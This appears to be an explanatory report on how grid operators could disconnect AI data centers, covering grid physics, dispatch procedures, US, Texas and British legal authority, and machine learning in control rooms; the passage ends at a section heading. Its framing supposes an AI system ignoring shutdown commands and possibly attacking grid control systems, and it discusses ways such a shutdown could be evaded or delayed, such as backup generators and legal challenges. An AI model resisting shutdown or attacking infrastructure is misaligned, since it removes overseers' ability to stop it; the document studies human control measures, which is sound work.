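# Machine learning in grid control rooms and human authority to disconnect AI data centers

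## What happens when a grid operator disconnects a large customer?

An electric power grid is the network of power plants, transformers and lines that supplies electricity to customers. Operators run it day and night from control rooms, where they monitor the network on screens and send commands to equipment many miles away. They can disconnect a customer with one of these commands, but they do so sparingly, to protect everyone else when power plants cannot meet demand or a line is overloaded.

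A growing share of the largest customers are data centers, buildings full of computers, many of which train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Engineers measure these customers' power demand in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. A Utah data center approved in May 2026 will need 9,000 MW, more than twice what the whole state typically uses, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand*.

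People who worry about AI safety have taken an interest in the power supply because a switch on the power line works whatever the software does. The people running an AI system normally stop it by ending the program, but that might not be possible if the system ignored the command or the company in charge refused to stop it. Disconnection is a crude remedy because it halts everything on the site. It also reaches only the sites that somebody has identified, and backup generators can keep the machines running.

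### Balance and frequency

A grid stores very little energy, so power plants have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. In North America, the large generators spin in step and produce a current that alternates at 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz. The generators slow down and the frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, and they speed up and the frequency rises when a large customer suddenly disconnects. A large enough change in either direction can damage equipment.

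How fast the frequency rises depends on the size of the lost load relative to the size of the grid. The standard approximation for the initial rate, in hertz per second, is 60 × ΔP / (2 × H × S), where ΔP is the lost load, S is the total rating of the generators online, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply their full output. On a grid with 60,000 MW of generators online and an H of 4 seconds, losing a 75 MW customer raises the frequency by about a hundredth of a hertz per second, which the automatic controls on power plants absorb easily. Losing 1,000 MW raises it by an eighth of a hertz per second. That is a significant disturbance, so an operator disconnecting a campus of that size has good reason to prepare the power plants first or to disconnect it in stages.

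Data centers complicate this because they also disconnect themselves when they sense a disturbance on the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the mandatory reliability standards for the continent's grids, examined about 33,300 MW of operating data centers. SAN reported that grid models could not predict how 77% of that load would behave in a disturbance, and in May 2026 NERC issued an alert at its highest level.

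### Who gives the order and who owns the switch

Transmission lines carry electricity long distances at roughly 115,000 to 500,000 volts or more. They use high voltage because the same power then needs less current, and current heats the wire. Substations lower the voltage and feed the electricity into distribution lines, which run down streets.

Two organizations usually share the work. The grid operator balances supply and demand for a whole region but usually owns no wires, while the utility owns the lines and switches. According to *Manual 13: Emergency Operations* (PJM, 2026), the grid operator PJM serves 65 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Its dispatchers, who direct the system in real time, have "absolute authority to order load shed", which means cutting off customers to keep the rest of the grid running. They then ask the utility's dispatcher to disconnect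 the customers, so a disconnection in PJM's territory ordinarily involves at least two control rooms.

### Breakers, SCADA and the energy management system

Disconnecting a large customer means opening a breaker, a switch that can interrupt a very large current. At transmission voltage, a breaker typically opens within a few cycles of the alternating current, or less than a tenth of a second. Breakers are in substations, most of which have no staff on site.

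To reach them, the control room uses a system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects measurements from the field and carries commands back. Even a small or mid-sized utility receives thousands of measurements every few seconds, according to *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*, a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory review (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024). The energy management system runs on top of SCADA. One of its programs, the state estimator, combines the measurements into a consistent picture of the grid. Another, contingency analysis, removes each line, transformer and generator from that picture in turn and calculates what would happen to the rest.

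Anderson and colleagues describe a simulated grid in which three parallel lines join two substations. One line is out of service, and the other two each carry about 70% of their limit. An experienced operator sees at once that if either failed, the other would have to carry about 140%. The software, which solves the full equations, calculates an overload of 34.8%, close to the operator's 40%. The overloaded line would trip, its power would shift to other lines, and those might trip too. Operators disconnect customers to prevent this kind of cascade, and they act on the calculation, before anything has failed. In principle, utilities have to make this assessment every 30 minutes, and most make it every five.

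A data center of 75 MW or more, which the industry calls a large load, usually has its own substation. Power in a three-phase line equals √3 times the voltage times the current. At 12,470 volts, a common voltage for street-level lines in the United States, 75 MW would need nearly 3,500 amperes, several times what one such line normally carries. At 138,000 volts, it needs about 314 amperes. The data center therefore takes its power from the transmission system and lowers the voltage on its own site.

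A data center campus with its own substation is supplied through a few breakers that serve no one else, so a dispatcher can disconnect it without cutting power to other customers. Opening the breaker on a street-level line would cut power to all the homes and shops on it, and perhaps a clinic. Large customers usually have two or more incoming lines, and the dispatcher has to open the breakers on every one.

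### One order, from decision to open breaker

Suppose a 200 MW data center draws its power through an overloaded line in PJM's territory, and disconnecting it would relieve the line. PJM's load-shedding rules generally specify how many megawatts to cut and let the utility choose the circuits. An order naming one customer would go through the same process with that choice already made, so the timings below are the best available guide to how long it would take.

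When an overloaded line may require disconnecting a customer, PJM has its dispatcher and the utility's dispatcher contact each other immediately. They compare the measured flow on the line with the state estimator's figure, then compare their records of what the line can carry. If the figures differ and they can't explain why, both sides use the more cautious value. Next they look for a way to relieve the overload without disconnecting customers, such as rerouting power by switching or changing the output of generators already running. The remedy has to work within 5 minutes if the flow is above the line's highest emergency rating, or within 15 minutes if it is above only the next rating down. If no remedy will work in time, PJM orders the disconnection without further delay.

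PJM follows a different timeline for a small set of limits that protect whole regions. It warns utilities once the flow has exceeded such a limit for 5 minutes, orders the load cut at 25 minutes, and expects the load to be off by 30. Anderson and colleagues give 15 minutes as the usual allowance for limits of this type, half of what PJM allows.

The order is normally spoken. NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* require the person receiving an emergency instruction to repeat it back, and the person who issued it to confirm that the repetition is correct or issue the instruction again. If the receiver does not reply or has not understood, the issuer must take some alternative action. PJM can also broadcast an instruction to many utilities at once, and the issuer must then verify that at least one of them received it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates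 the interstate grid, approved these rules in 2015 in its order *Communications Reliability Standards*.

NERC sets no time limit for the exchange, but a few sentences over the telephone should take less than a minute when both sides know the equipment. The repetition is meant to prevent mistakes such as opening the wrong breaker, which could black out a hospital or make the overload worse.

The utility's dispatcher then finds the substation on the SCADA display and selects the breakers. Most systems require one action to select each breaker and another to operate it, which helps prevent accidental operation. The command goes to a controller in the substation, which releases the breaker's mechanism. PJM allows 5 minutes for all these steps after issuing the directive. The breaker takes a fraction of a second to open, and human actions take up nearly all the remaining time.

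Operators confirm the disconnection through the same system. They check both that the breaker's symbol on the display has changed from closed to open and that the flow on the line has dropped to zero, because a sensor can show a breaker as open when it is not. The utility's dispatcher then tells PJM how many megawatts were disconnected and keeps them off until PJM cancels the order. When PJM restores load in stages, it has each utility confirm what it has reconnected before the next stage begins.

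If the remote command fails, a crew goes to the substation. Anderson and colleagues describe field workers who drive to the site and "turn the crank" by hand. The control room stays in charge throughout. *Communications*, part of the switching rules of SnoPUD, a public utility in Washington State, requires the system operator to speak directly to the employee at the switch by radio, or by telephone if the radio does not work. Both lines must be recorded. Speakers identify themselves by name, and the receiver must repeat the location, equipment and action exactly.

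This step has no standard time. The drive and the switching together might take minutes in a city and an hour or more in open country or a storm, so PJM's 5-minute target can't be met unless somebody is already at the site. A dispatcher in a hurry can instead open remote breakers further up the line, which is quick but can also cut power to neighboring customers.

### Named disconnections, rotating outages and automatic shedding

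People often use "load shedding" for every deliberate cut, which blurs differences that matter a great deal for a data center.

A disconnection order names the customer that someone has decided should lose its supply. The utility then opens the breakers that feed that customer's site, which it can do without other customers noticing.

When a power shortage requires rotating load shedding, PJM's energy management system compares demand with available supply in each zone and calculates how many megawatts each short zone must cut. PJM may not order a zone to cut load solely because another zone lacks capacity. Utility dispatchers then choose which circuits to disconnect, sparing places such as hospitals, police stations, wastewater plants, telecommunications sites and the gas facilities that feed power plants. Where feasible, they rotate the outage so that no group of customers is without power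 for the whole emergency. PJM does not name data centers among the priority loads, but a campus with its own transmission connection may escape a rotation that works through local distribution lines.

Shortages of this kind build up over hours or days, and grid operators take many steps before any customer loses power. PJM last cut customers' power for lack of generating capacity in the winter of 1994. It came under strain again in October 2026, and the US Department of Energy issued an emergency order. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reported that the order allowed large customers to be moved onto backup power. The pseudonymous newsletter writer kilovar1959, in *The October Tell*, adds that this was a last resort, available only just before or during the most severe of three alert levels. PJM never came close to that level and never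 called on the backup generators.

Automatic shedding involves no human decision at the time. Engineers choose the frequency thresholds and the circuits in advance, and relays, small devices that measure the frequency, open breakers when it falls too low. The first relays typically act a little above 59 hertz and others follow at lower steps, to stop the fall before power plants disconnect to protect themselves, which PJM expects at 57.5 hertz. The relays will cut off a data center only if engineers have included its circuit. If the first step of relays does not restore the frequency and slower procedures cannot act in time, PJM's dispatchers order more load to be shed. They try to leave the circuits with relays out of any manual cut so that automatic shedding remains available as a last defense.

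These cuts are all justified by the condition of the grid. PJM defines an emergency as a threat to the grid's frequency or equipment, too little or too much generating capacity, a fuel shortage, or natural events and "man-made threats" that call for cautious operation. An AI system that will not stop doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories unless it also endangers the power supply. The October 2026 order was also based on a shortage. Neither that order nor PJM's definition is a precedent for cutting power to stop an AI system, although documents about grid emergencies are weak evidence of whether anyone has ever given such an order.

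### The baseline without machine learning

No step in a disconnection needs machine learning, meaning software that derives its behavior from example data. Two people can give and confirm the order by telephone. The remote command needs SCADA, a communication link and a working breaker. If the link fails, a crew with a radio can disconnect the customer instead, though more slowly.

The decision to disconnect is the step that uses the most software, but the core of that software is conventional and based on physics. The state estimator and contingency analysis solve the power flow equations on a model of the network. Each run for the western grid covers more than 9,000 possible failures, which is more than any person could work through. Researchers have proposed AI techniques for this work since the 1970s, but as of August 2024 Anderson and colleagues judged that few, if any, were in use in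 utility control rooms. They attribute this to the grid's constantly changing layout, which makes it hard to assemble valid training data.

PJM advises utilities to consider automated programs in their energy management systems to help them shed the right amount of load within 5 minutes. Such a program can work without machine learning, using a fixed list of circuits and a running total. It saves far more effort in a rotating outage across many circuits than in an order to disconnect one campus.

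*Digital Twin + AI* (Choi, Jain and Zhang, 2024), a National Renewable Energy Laboratory presentation that favors more AI in control rooms, traces an operator's work from measurement through analysis and recommendation to action and verification. It describes AI contributing to the forecasts, data and recommendations, while operators with NERC certification make the final decision. An order to disconnect a named customer can skip most of these steps, because whoever gives the order has already chosen the customer. The control room still has to work out whether the grid can handle the loss, and for a 1,000 MW campus the dispatcher has to go back to the screens to do so.

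## Who may order a data center off the grid, and on what grounds?

A dispatcher needs legal authority to disconnect a data center, and in the United States that authority comes from several sources. Federal reliability standards let grid operators cut off customers to protect the grid. States regulate how utilities treat their retail customers, which include most data centers. The US Department of Energy can issue emergency orders. Texas passed a law in 2025 on cutting off very large customers. PJM asked for a related power in 2026, and FERC rejected most of the request.

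### The standing authority of grid operators

Congress made NERC's reliability standards enforceable in 2005. One of them, TOP-001, requires the transmission operator, which runs the high-voltage lines in an area, to keep that area reliable by acting itself or instructing others. Another, IRO-001, gives similar authority to the reliability coordinator, which oversees a wider region. PJM fills both roles in its territory. A utility that receives an instruction must carry it out unless it physically can't or doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements.

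The operator doesn't need the customer's consent, a court order or a government declaration of emergency to order a data center off the grid. The utility can't refuse the order simply because the customer is valuable or has threatened to sue. The standards don't exempt any data center, whatever its size.

Operators may use this authority only to keep the grid running reliably. The Federal Power Act, the main US law on interstate electricity, defines reliable operation as keeping the system within its thermal, voltage and stability limits so that a sudden disturbance, including a cybersecurity incident, doesn't cause cascading failures. An operator could therefore disconnect a data center whose computers were attacking the grid's control systems, or whose power use was swinging so sharply that it endangered nearby equipment. But these standards would give the operator no basis for disconnecting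 a data center that drew power normally while an AI system inside it did harm elsewhere.

The standards apply to organizations registered with NERC, mainly grid operators, utilities and power plant owners. A data center that only buys electricity has traditionally fallen outside that group, so the instruction goes to its utility. The utility can still disconnect the data center because it controls the breakers, but curtailment requires the customer to reduce its own use. Most of the new rules of 2025 and 2026 try to create a duty to do so.

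### Texas Senate Bill 6

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates a grid that lies entirely inside the state and has few links to its neighbors. FERC therefore has little authority over its rates and services, and Texas legislators can decide for themselves how utilities treat large customers.

The main provisions of Texas Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, cover customers that want 75 MW or more at one site. If such a customer connects after December 31, 2025, its utility must have a procedure for cutting its load during firm load shedding, and any equipment the procedure needs must be in place before the customer connects. Firm load is the demand of customers entitled to uninterrupted service. ERCOT sheds it only after other ways of balancing the grid have failed. It did so in February 2021, when a winter storm shut down power plants and ERCOT ordered cuts of up to 20,000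 MW.

Some press accounts called this provision a "kill switch". The name may fit the equipment, which would let a utility cut off a whole campus at once, but the law allows its use only during a power shortage. The utility must also coordinate the cut with the customer where feasible. A separate provision lets ERCOT require large customers with backup generators to run them or reduce their load, but only during an energy emergency.

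The Public Utility Commission of Texas had to write rules to carry out the law. It proposed a rule on connecting large customers in March 2026 and adopted a softer version on September 18. The commission dropped a non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to meet their deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The fee would have been $50,000 per megawatt, or $3.75 million for a 75 MW site. The final rule charges a flat $100,000 to begin a study of the connection, according to Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026). A customer can also run up to 24 months behind schedule before its utility has to report the unused capacity to ERCOT. These terms govern places in the queue and their cost, and they add no new grounds for disconnecting a customer already on the grid.

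Texas officials moved much faster when they wanted to keep data centers from connecting. On August 3, 2026, Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking grid connections, and ERCOT stopped approving the energizing of data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more the same day. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by November 28 that this pause had ended. A separate freeze on environmental permits had ended by November 16. The pause also limits how many sites Senate Bill 6's disconnection procedure covers so far, because the procedure applies only to customers connected from January 2026 onward.

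Refusing a connection is legally and practically simpler than removing one. A developer waiting for power has no service to lose, and an audit is enough reason to delay the connection. Once a campus is operating, its owner has contracts, customers and equipment that depend on the supply. In November 2026, the commission's staff proposed a standard contract for large customers. National Law Review reports that it would let ERCOT reallocate a customer's transmission capacity in specified circumstances. This would be a rule about sharing capacity rather than disconnecting customers, and the commission was taking comments on it until December 14.

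Texas also lets data centers draw more power if they give ERCOT day-to-day control over part of their demand. Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026) describes how ERCOT will study a group of large projects together and give each one a firm allowance with no duty to curtail. A project that wants more can become a "provisional controllable load resource", which may draw up to its full requested demand but must follow ERCOT's dispatch instructions at all times, including instructions to reduce.

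Suppose a data center wants 300 MW and receives a firm allowance of 120 MW. If it accepts controllable status, ERCOT can tell it to give up some or all of the other 180 MW whenever the grid is congested, even without an emergency. The 120 MW stays firm. ERCOT can use this power in more situations than firm load shedding, but the developer chose to accept the duty, and the data center reduces its own load.

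### PJM's attempt to cut new data centers first

PJM has a more pressing shortage and less legal freedom. Its capacity auctions pay power plants to be available in future years, and the July 2026 auction fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM needs for 2028 and 2029, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). That month, PJM's board announced a package of measures, including two related to disconnection: a registry of large loads and a plan to curtail new large customers before others.

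Under the plan, a new large customer could connect either by bringing its own new generating capacity or by agreeing to curtail its power use in the run-up to a grid emergency. PJM called this arrangement Interim Resource Adequacy Service. A new data center without matching power plants would have been curtailed before homes and existing businesses.

On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected PJM's curtailment plan on the grounds that it would intrude on the states' authority over retail rates and appeared to discriminate against large loads. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’* and Howland's (2026) *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* both report these grounds. According to T&D World, FERC approved PJM's registry, which will record the location, capacity supply and expected growth of each customer of 50 MW or more.

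The first ground comes from the Federal Power Act, which divides regulation between FERC and the states. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales between power companies. States regulate retail sales to final customers, which normally include data centers that buy from their local utility. Deciding which retail customer loses service first is close to deciding what service each has bought, and PJM's plan would have set that order for every state in its region.

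The discrimination objection depends on whether a new data center differs from other customers in a way that justifies different treatment. PJM can argue that it does, because a customer who arrives without new generation adds to a shortage that everyone else must share. The counterargument is that an older data center or factory uses the same scarce supply, megawatt for megawatt, and merely arrived earlier. FERC found that the plan appeared discriminatory, which left room for a better-justified version, but the objection about state authority would be harder to fix by redrafting.

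FERC had already declined to give PJM a related power when it rejected a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor, which watches for market abuse and inefficiency, RTO Insider (2026) reported. The monitor had asked the commission to find that PJM may refuse transmission service to large loads it can't serve reliably. Groups on both sides of the data center debate opposed the request. Power companies protested, the Data Center Coalition asked for dismissal, and the Natural Resources Defense Council and Sierra Club objected that the request was vague and would intrude on state authority.

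The commission still claims some authority over large loads. In a June 2026 order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested a definition that begins with a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW. According to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development* (2026), FERC also claimed exclusive authority in that order over how grid companies study transmission service for these customers, but left much of the remaining jurisdiction unsettled. FERC can therefore control how a data center joins the grid more readily than its place in the sequence in which a utility disconnects customers.

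Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* concluded that, in practice, PJM can't single out large new users to lose power before homes, hospitals or schools. FERC commissioner David Rosner nonetheless said that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers in an emergency. He called on state regulators to write clear rules requiring this, and said operators should exhaust voluntary reductions first.

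The ruling should leave PJM's real-time authority intact. If a line is about to fail and disconnecting a nearby data center is the effective remedy, the reliability standards still allow PJM to order it, because the order is based on the customer's position on the network. PJM lost a standing rule that would have ranked customers in advance for a general shortage.

States have begun to write mostly financial terms for large customers. Pennsylvania's utility commission recently adopted a model for contracts with customers of 50 MW or more. K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers* (2026) describes a period of three to five years in which the customer's demand grows, followed by an initial term of at least five years. The customer owes minimum charges even if it chooses to reduce or end its service. The model is guidance,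 and the commission will settle terms utility by utility, so it will have repeated chances to address the order in which customers are cut.

### Curtailment by consent

PJM made its next filing on large loads on November 16, 2026. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) describes a proposal to study new data centers and new power plants in a single 12-month process. The filing also relies on three new transmission services that customers can choose if they are willing to limit their use of the grid.

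According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), a customer on one of these services must show that it can reduce its use within five minutes of an instruction. A first failure to follow a curtailment instruction would bring a 120-day suspension, and a second would end the service. PJM could penalize an individual customer, a power the reliability standards don't give it, but only if that customer had signed up for the service and broken its terms.

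FERC is more likely to accept this approach because FERC asked for it. In December 2025 it told PJM to create such options for customers located beside power plants, and it largely upheld that decision in June 2026, as National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) explains. PJM has asked for the new services to take effect on March 16, 2027.

The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains, has proposed a service whose customers would stop drawing power from the grid whenever the local price passed $25 per megawatt-hour, according to Holland & Knight. Cuts could become routine at that price, so a data center on this service would need to be able to shut down or run on its own power often. It would have agreed to do so for commercial reasons.

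### Emergency orders from the Department of Energy

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the Energy Secretary emergency power over the electricity system. The secretary can use it during a war, or after finding an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes". The secretary can act without notice or a hearing.

"Other causes" looks broad enough to cover almost anything, including a dangerous AI system, but the remedies are much narrower. The secretary may order temporary connections and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity, all of which are ways of getting power to where it is needed. The section's wording gives little support for treating an order to deliver power to everyone except one data center as a delivery order, and the 2026 orders don't test that argument.

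The department used this authority repeatedly in 2026, mainly to keep power plants available. The Vanguard USA's *DOE Renews Emergency Order for Wagner Unit 4 Through Dec. 31* (2026) describes one case in Maryland, a 397 MW generator that an environmental agreement limits to 438 hours a year on fuel oil. By August, PJM estimated that the unit had no hours left for 2026. The department's order, renewed in November, lets PJM run the unit past that limit only in specified circumstances, such as a declared or expected maximum generation alert.

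The October order on backup power, in force from October 13 to 16, also covered data centers, though PJM never called on their generators. T&D World reports that the department estimates more than 35,000 MW of backup generation is unused nationwide.

Even if PJM had used the generators, the computers could have kept running. Moving a data center onto its own generators takes its demand off the grid, which helps in a shortage. Stopping the computing would require cutting off both grid and backup power, and Section 202(c) orders like October's would not help do that.

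### Critical-load status

In Texas, utilities try to spare customers with critical-load status during planned cuts, but the status doesn't guarantee supply. Critical-load public safety customers, such as hospitals, are those whose electric service is crucial to public safety. Critical-load industrial customers are those for whom an interruption would create a dangerous or life-threatening condition on their own premises.

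The customer applies, and the customer, the utility and the company that sells the electricity decide together. If they disagree, the utility decides. A data center's owner would normally apply, since the owner holds the electricity account. An AI company renting space in the building would have to persuade the owner, and a hospital or government agency using the AI company's service would have to go through the AI company.

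The industrial definition fits most data centers poorly because it covers danger on the premises. A power loss might stop the cooling or strain the batteries, but the serious consequences of losing an AI service would usually occur elsewhere. The public safety definition is not limited to the premises. A data center that hosts emergency dispatch or hospital systems could reasonably claim to qualify under it, even if most of the site does unrelated work.

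Senate Bill 6 exempts critical-load industrial customers from its load-shedding procedure. It doesn't exempt public safety customers in the same terms, although utilities generally try to spare them. Rosner's proposed order of cuts makes a similar distinction, putting data centers first only if they serve no critical function. These distinctions are hard to apply to data centers because a single building can hold thousands of customers' programs, and a breaker can't cut off a chatbot while sparing the hospital records stored alongside it.

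Federal policy has also moved toward protecting some AI sites. A May 2025 executive order on advanced nuclear reactors told the Energy Secretary to begin designating certain AI data centers, located at or working with department sites, as critical defense facilities. The designation would give the owner, and probably the Department of Defense, a strong objection to any optional cut, but it wouldn't stop an operator from responding to an overload.

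### Great Britain

Britain's single system operator, the publicly owned National Energy System Operator, instructs local network companies to reduce demand when the grid is in danger. It can also instruct large customers connected directly to the transmission system. In a long shortage, the Electricity Supply Emergency Code provides for planned outages in three-hour blocks and protects sites such as major hospitals. The Energy Act 1976 lets ministers regulate or prohibit the use of electricity in an emergency affecting energy supplies. As in the United States, all of these powers concern the energy supply.

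The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 goes further, allowing the government to make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens the security of the country. The regulations can prohibit activities and allow the requisition or destruction of property. They must be urgently needed and proportionate. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones.

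A British government that believed an AI system was about to cause many deaths could plausibly use this act to order a data center off the grid, even without an electricity shortage. It would still have to show that existing laws were not enough. US federal law offers no comparable route to disconnection. No government has used these powers since Parliament passed the act, so nobody knows how quickly ministers would write the regulations or how a court would treat them. The British government has also classed data centers as critical national infrastructure since 2024, which gives ministers a reason to keep them running.

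### When the danger is the AI system

None of the American powers described so far lists an AI system's behavior as a reason to disconnect a customer. Anyone who wanted to disconnect one for that reason would have to justify it under a law written for another purpose.

A utility might be able to disconnect a data center under its ordinary service rules. In Texas, a utility can disconnect a customer without notice for as long as a known dangerous condition exists. Utilities rely on rules like this for damaged wiring, gas leaks and fires. The wording could be read to cover a dangerous AI system, but a utility has no expertise in judging one. It would also face a claim for very large losses if a court limited the rule to its usual uses, so its lawyers would probably want a government order first.

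The Federal Power Act's second emergency section, 215A, comes closer to authorizing an order to a data center. If the President declares a grid security emergency in writing, the Energy Secretary can order the measures needed to protect or restore critical electric infrastructure. The secretary can issue these orders to users of that infrastructure as well as its owners and operators. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can extend it. The grounds include a malicious electronic act that could disrupt devices or networks essential to the grid.

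Section 215A might well cover an AI system breaking into utility control systems. A court would have to decide whether an act is malicious when no person intended it, though the government could argue that a person built, released or failed to stop the system. The section wouldn't cover an AI system attacking banks or helping someone make a weapon while the grid ran normally.

State governors have wider emergency powers. Texas law defines a disaster to include actual or imminent severe damage or loss of life from any natural or man-made cause, and lets the governor commandeer private property to deal with one. A governor could try to use a disaster declaration against a data center. In August 2020, Los Angeles Mayor Eric Garcetti used emergency powers in a similar way when he had the utility cut off a house in the Hollywood Hills where the tenants had repeatedly held parties during the pandemic.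 The case shows that officials can order a named customer disconnected for public safety reasons unrelated to the grid, but it involved one household and a utility the city owned.

In June 2021, officials in China's Sichuan province gave power companies two days to stop supplying 26 suspected cryptocurrency mines. The mines were an easier target than AI data centers because the national government had already turned against the industry and the owners had little chance of getting a court to block the order. The case is still the closest precedent for a government deliberately ordering computers disconnected, and it suggests that the physical disconnection can happen quickly when no one disputes the authority to order it.

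Recent AI laws generally regulate developers and don't address the power supply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, and is enforced through civil penalties. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That power covers making the model available to others and doesn't let the Commission disconnect the company's data centers.

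In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of control. A company that deployed a system without taking part in the testing would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department also issues emergency grid orders, but the bill doesn't let it use the test results to order a disconnection.

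An earlier California bill, Senate Bill 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down the models it covered, and operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using for those models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill would have left the shutdown controls with the companies, so they would have worked only if the company complied and its software responded.

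### Who could challenge an order, and how long it would take

The data center's owner would have the clearest right to sue, because it would lose its service. An AI company with computers on the site could also sue over its own losses. The utility might challenge the order too, or ask a judge whether it had to comply. A state commission could object if a federal agency took over a decision about retail customers, an objection that helped defeat PJM's plan.

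How long a challenge takes depends on who issued the order. Under the Federal Power Act, someone who objects to an order from FERC or the Energy Secretary has 30 days to ask the agency to reconsider, and must do so before going to a federal appeals court. The order stays in force throughout unless the agency or the court suspends it. FERC took about six months to decide the requests to reconsider its December 2025 order on PJM, and a full appeal can take a year or more. A data center with a weak claim to urgent relief would be off the grid for most of that time.

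A judge can act much sooner on a request for a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are until the court can hear the case. A federal judge can issue one the same day, sometimes before hearing from the other side, in which case it lasts up to 14 days unless extended. The judge considers whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money can't repair, and where the public interest lies. A data center owner would find it hard to show that lost revenue is that kind of harm. It would have a much better argument that it is likely to win if the government had acted without clear authority in a statute.

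In April 1952, President Harry Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, relying on his general powers as president. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later because Congress had not authorized the seizure. A president who ordered a data center off the grid without authorization from Congress would face the same objection.

The utility could cause the first delay, before anyone reaches a court. It has a duty to serve its customers, and the reliability standards excuse it from following an instruction that would break the law. A dispatcher who receives an order about an overloaded line knows that the order is lawful. A dispatcher told to cut off a data center because its AI is dangerous would call a supervisor, who would call the legal department, and nobody has published a procedure for what happens next. The utility could take hours to act on an order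 that takes minutes to carry out.

Congress has dealt with a similar problem in coal mining. A 1977 law defines what counts as an imminent danger to the public and lets federal inspectors stop a surface mine immediately, without a hearing, if they find one. An owner who then asks for temporary relief must receive a decision within five days. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 1981, reasoning that an emergency can justify acting before a hearing.

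## What does machine learning do in grid control rooms today?

Control rooms use machine learning every day to forecast electricity demand and wind and solar output. Grid companies have been much slower to adopt it for the decisions that follow a forecast. Most machine learning software for dispatch, alarms and emergency advice is still in trials or research papers, and it leaves the action to a person.

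These tools are easiest to compare by how much they do before a person steps in. A tool can inform the operator with a number or a summary, recommend an action, prepare a command and carry it out once a person approves, or act alone. Which of these it does depends on its connections as well as its abilities, so the same program might only inform in one control room but act after approval in another, where engineers have connected it to the switching system.

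### Forecasting demand, wind and solar

A large steam plant can take many hours to heat up, so a grid operator has to decide today which plants will run tomorrow, based on a forecast of demand for each hour.

The forecasting model predicts demand from the forecast temperature and humidity, the hour, the day of the week, holidays and recent demand. Engineers train it on several years of records that pair those inputs with the demand that followed. Separate models predict wind output from wind speeds, and solar output from cloud cover and the position of the sun. Subtracting wind and solar from demand gives the net load, which other power plants and batteries have to supply.

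By the late 1990s, dozens of North American utilities were already using a neural network forecaster developed with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization funded mainly by utilities. Today's models use more data and forecast things that barely existed then.

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine learning tools already in use. One predicts how much charge the batteries on the Texas grid will hold, since an empty battery can't help in a shortage. The other predicts the demand of large flexible loads, such as cryptocurrency mines that cut their use when prices rise. Both tools update every hour and cover the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week hour by hour. Each averages the forecasts of seven kinds of model, and a neural network adds another forecast for some extreme weather.

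Suppose a grid operator forecasts demand of 80,000 MW for 5 p.m. tomorrow. The day-ahead market schedules power plants to meet what buyers have asked for. The operator compares that schedule with its own forecast and commits more plants if the schedule falls short. It also pays some plants and batteries to hold capacity in reserve.

If the forecast is 3% too low, demand reaches 82,400 MW and the schedule is 2,400 MW short, which equals the demand of 32 data centers using 75 MW each. The operator usually sees part of the gap coming because it updates the forecast through the day. It might start 1,800 MW of gas turbines in the early afternoon. The real-time dispatch program, which typically runs every five minutes, might add another 500 MW by raising the output of plants and batteries already online. Plants that follow an automatic signal every few seconds to keep the frequency steady would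 cover the last 100 MW. If these sources run out, the operator calls on its reserves, then on emergency measures, and finally orders utilities to shed load. Customers pay for the reserves every hour, even when the forecast is right.

Errors can add up. If the operator also expected 20,000 MW of wind power and received 10% less, the gap would grow to 4,400 MW. The worst errors tend to come in unusual weather, when supplies are often tight as well. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) notes that most learned models underperform on extreme weather, and proposes using generative AI to create more training examples of rare events. That could help, but only if the generated examples resemble real events, and there are few real events to compare them with.

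A forecast is on the first step of the scale because it only informs, but it still influences how much power plants generate. The dispatch program uses the short-term forecast to set new output targets and sends them to the plants without anyone approving each update. Dispatchers can correct the forecast by hand when they think it is wrong, and they could also adjust it for a planned disconnection. Before the breakers open on a 1,000 MW campus, a dispatcher could subtract 1,000 MW from the forecast so that the next run of the program lowers generation to match.

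### Finding the cheapest safe dispatch

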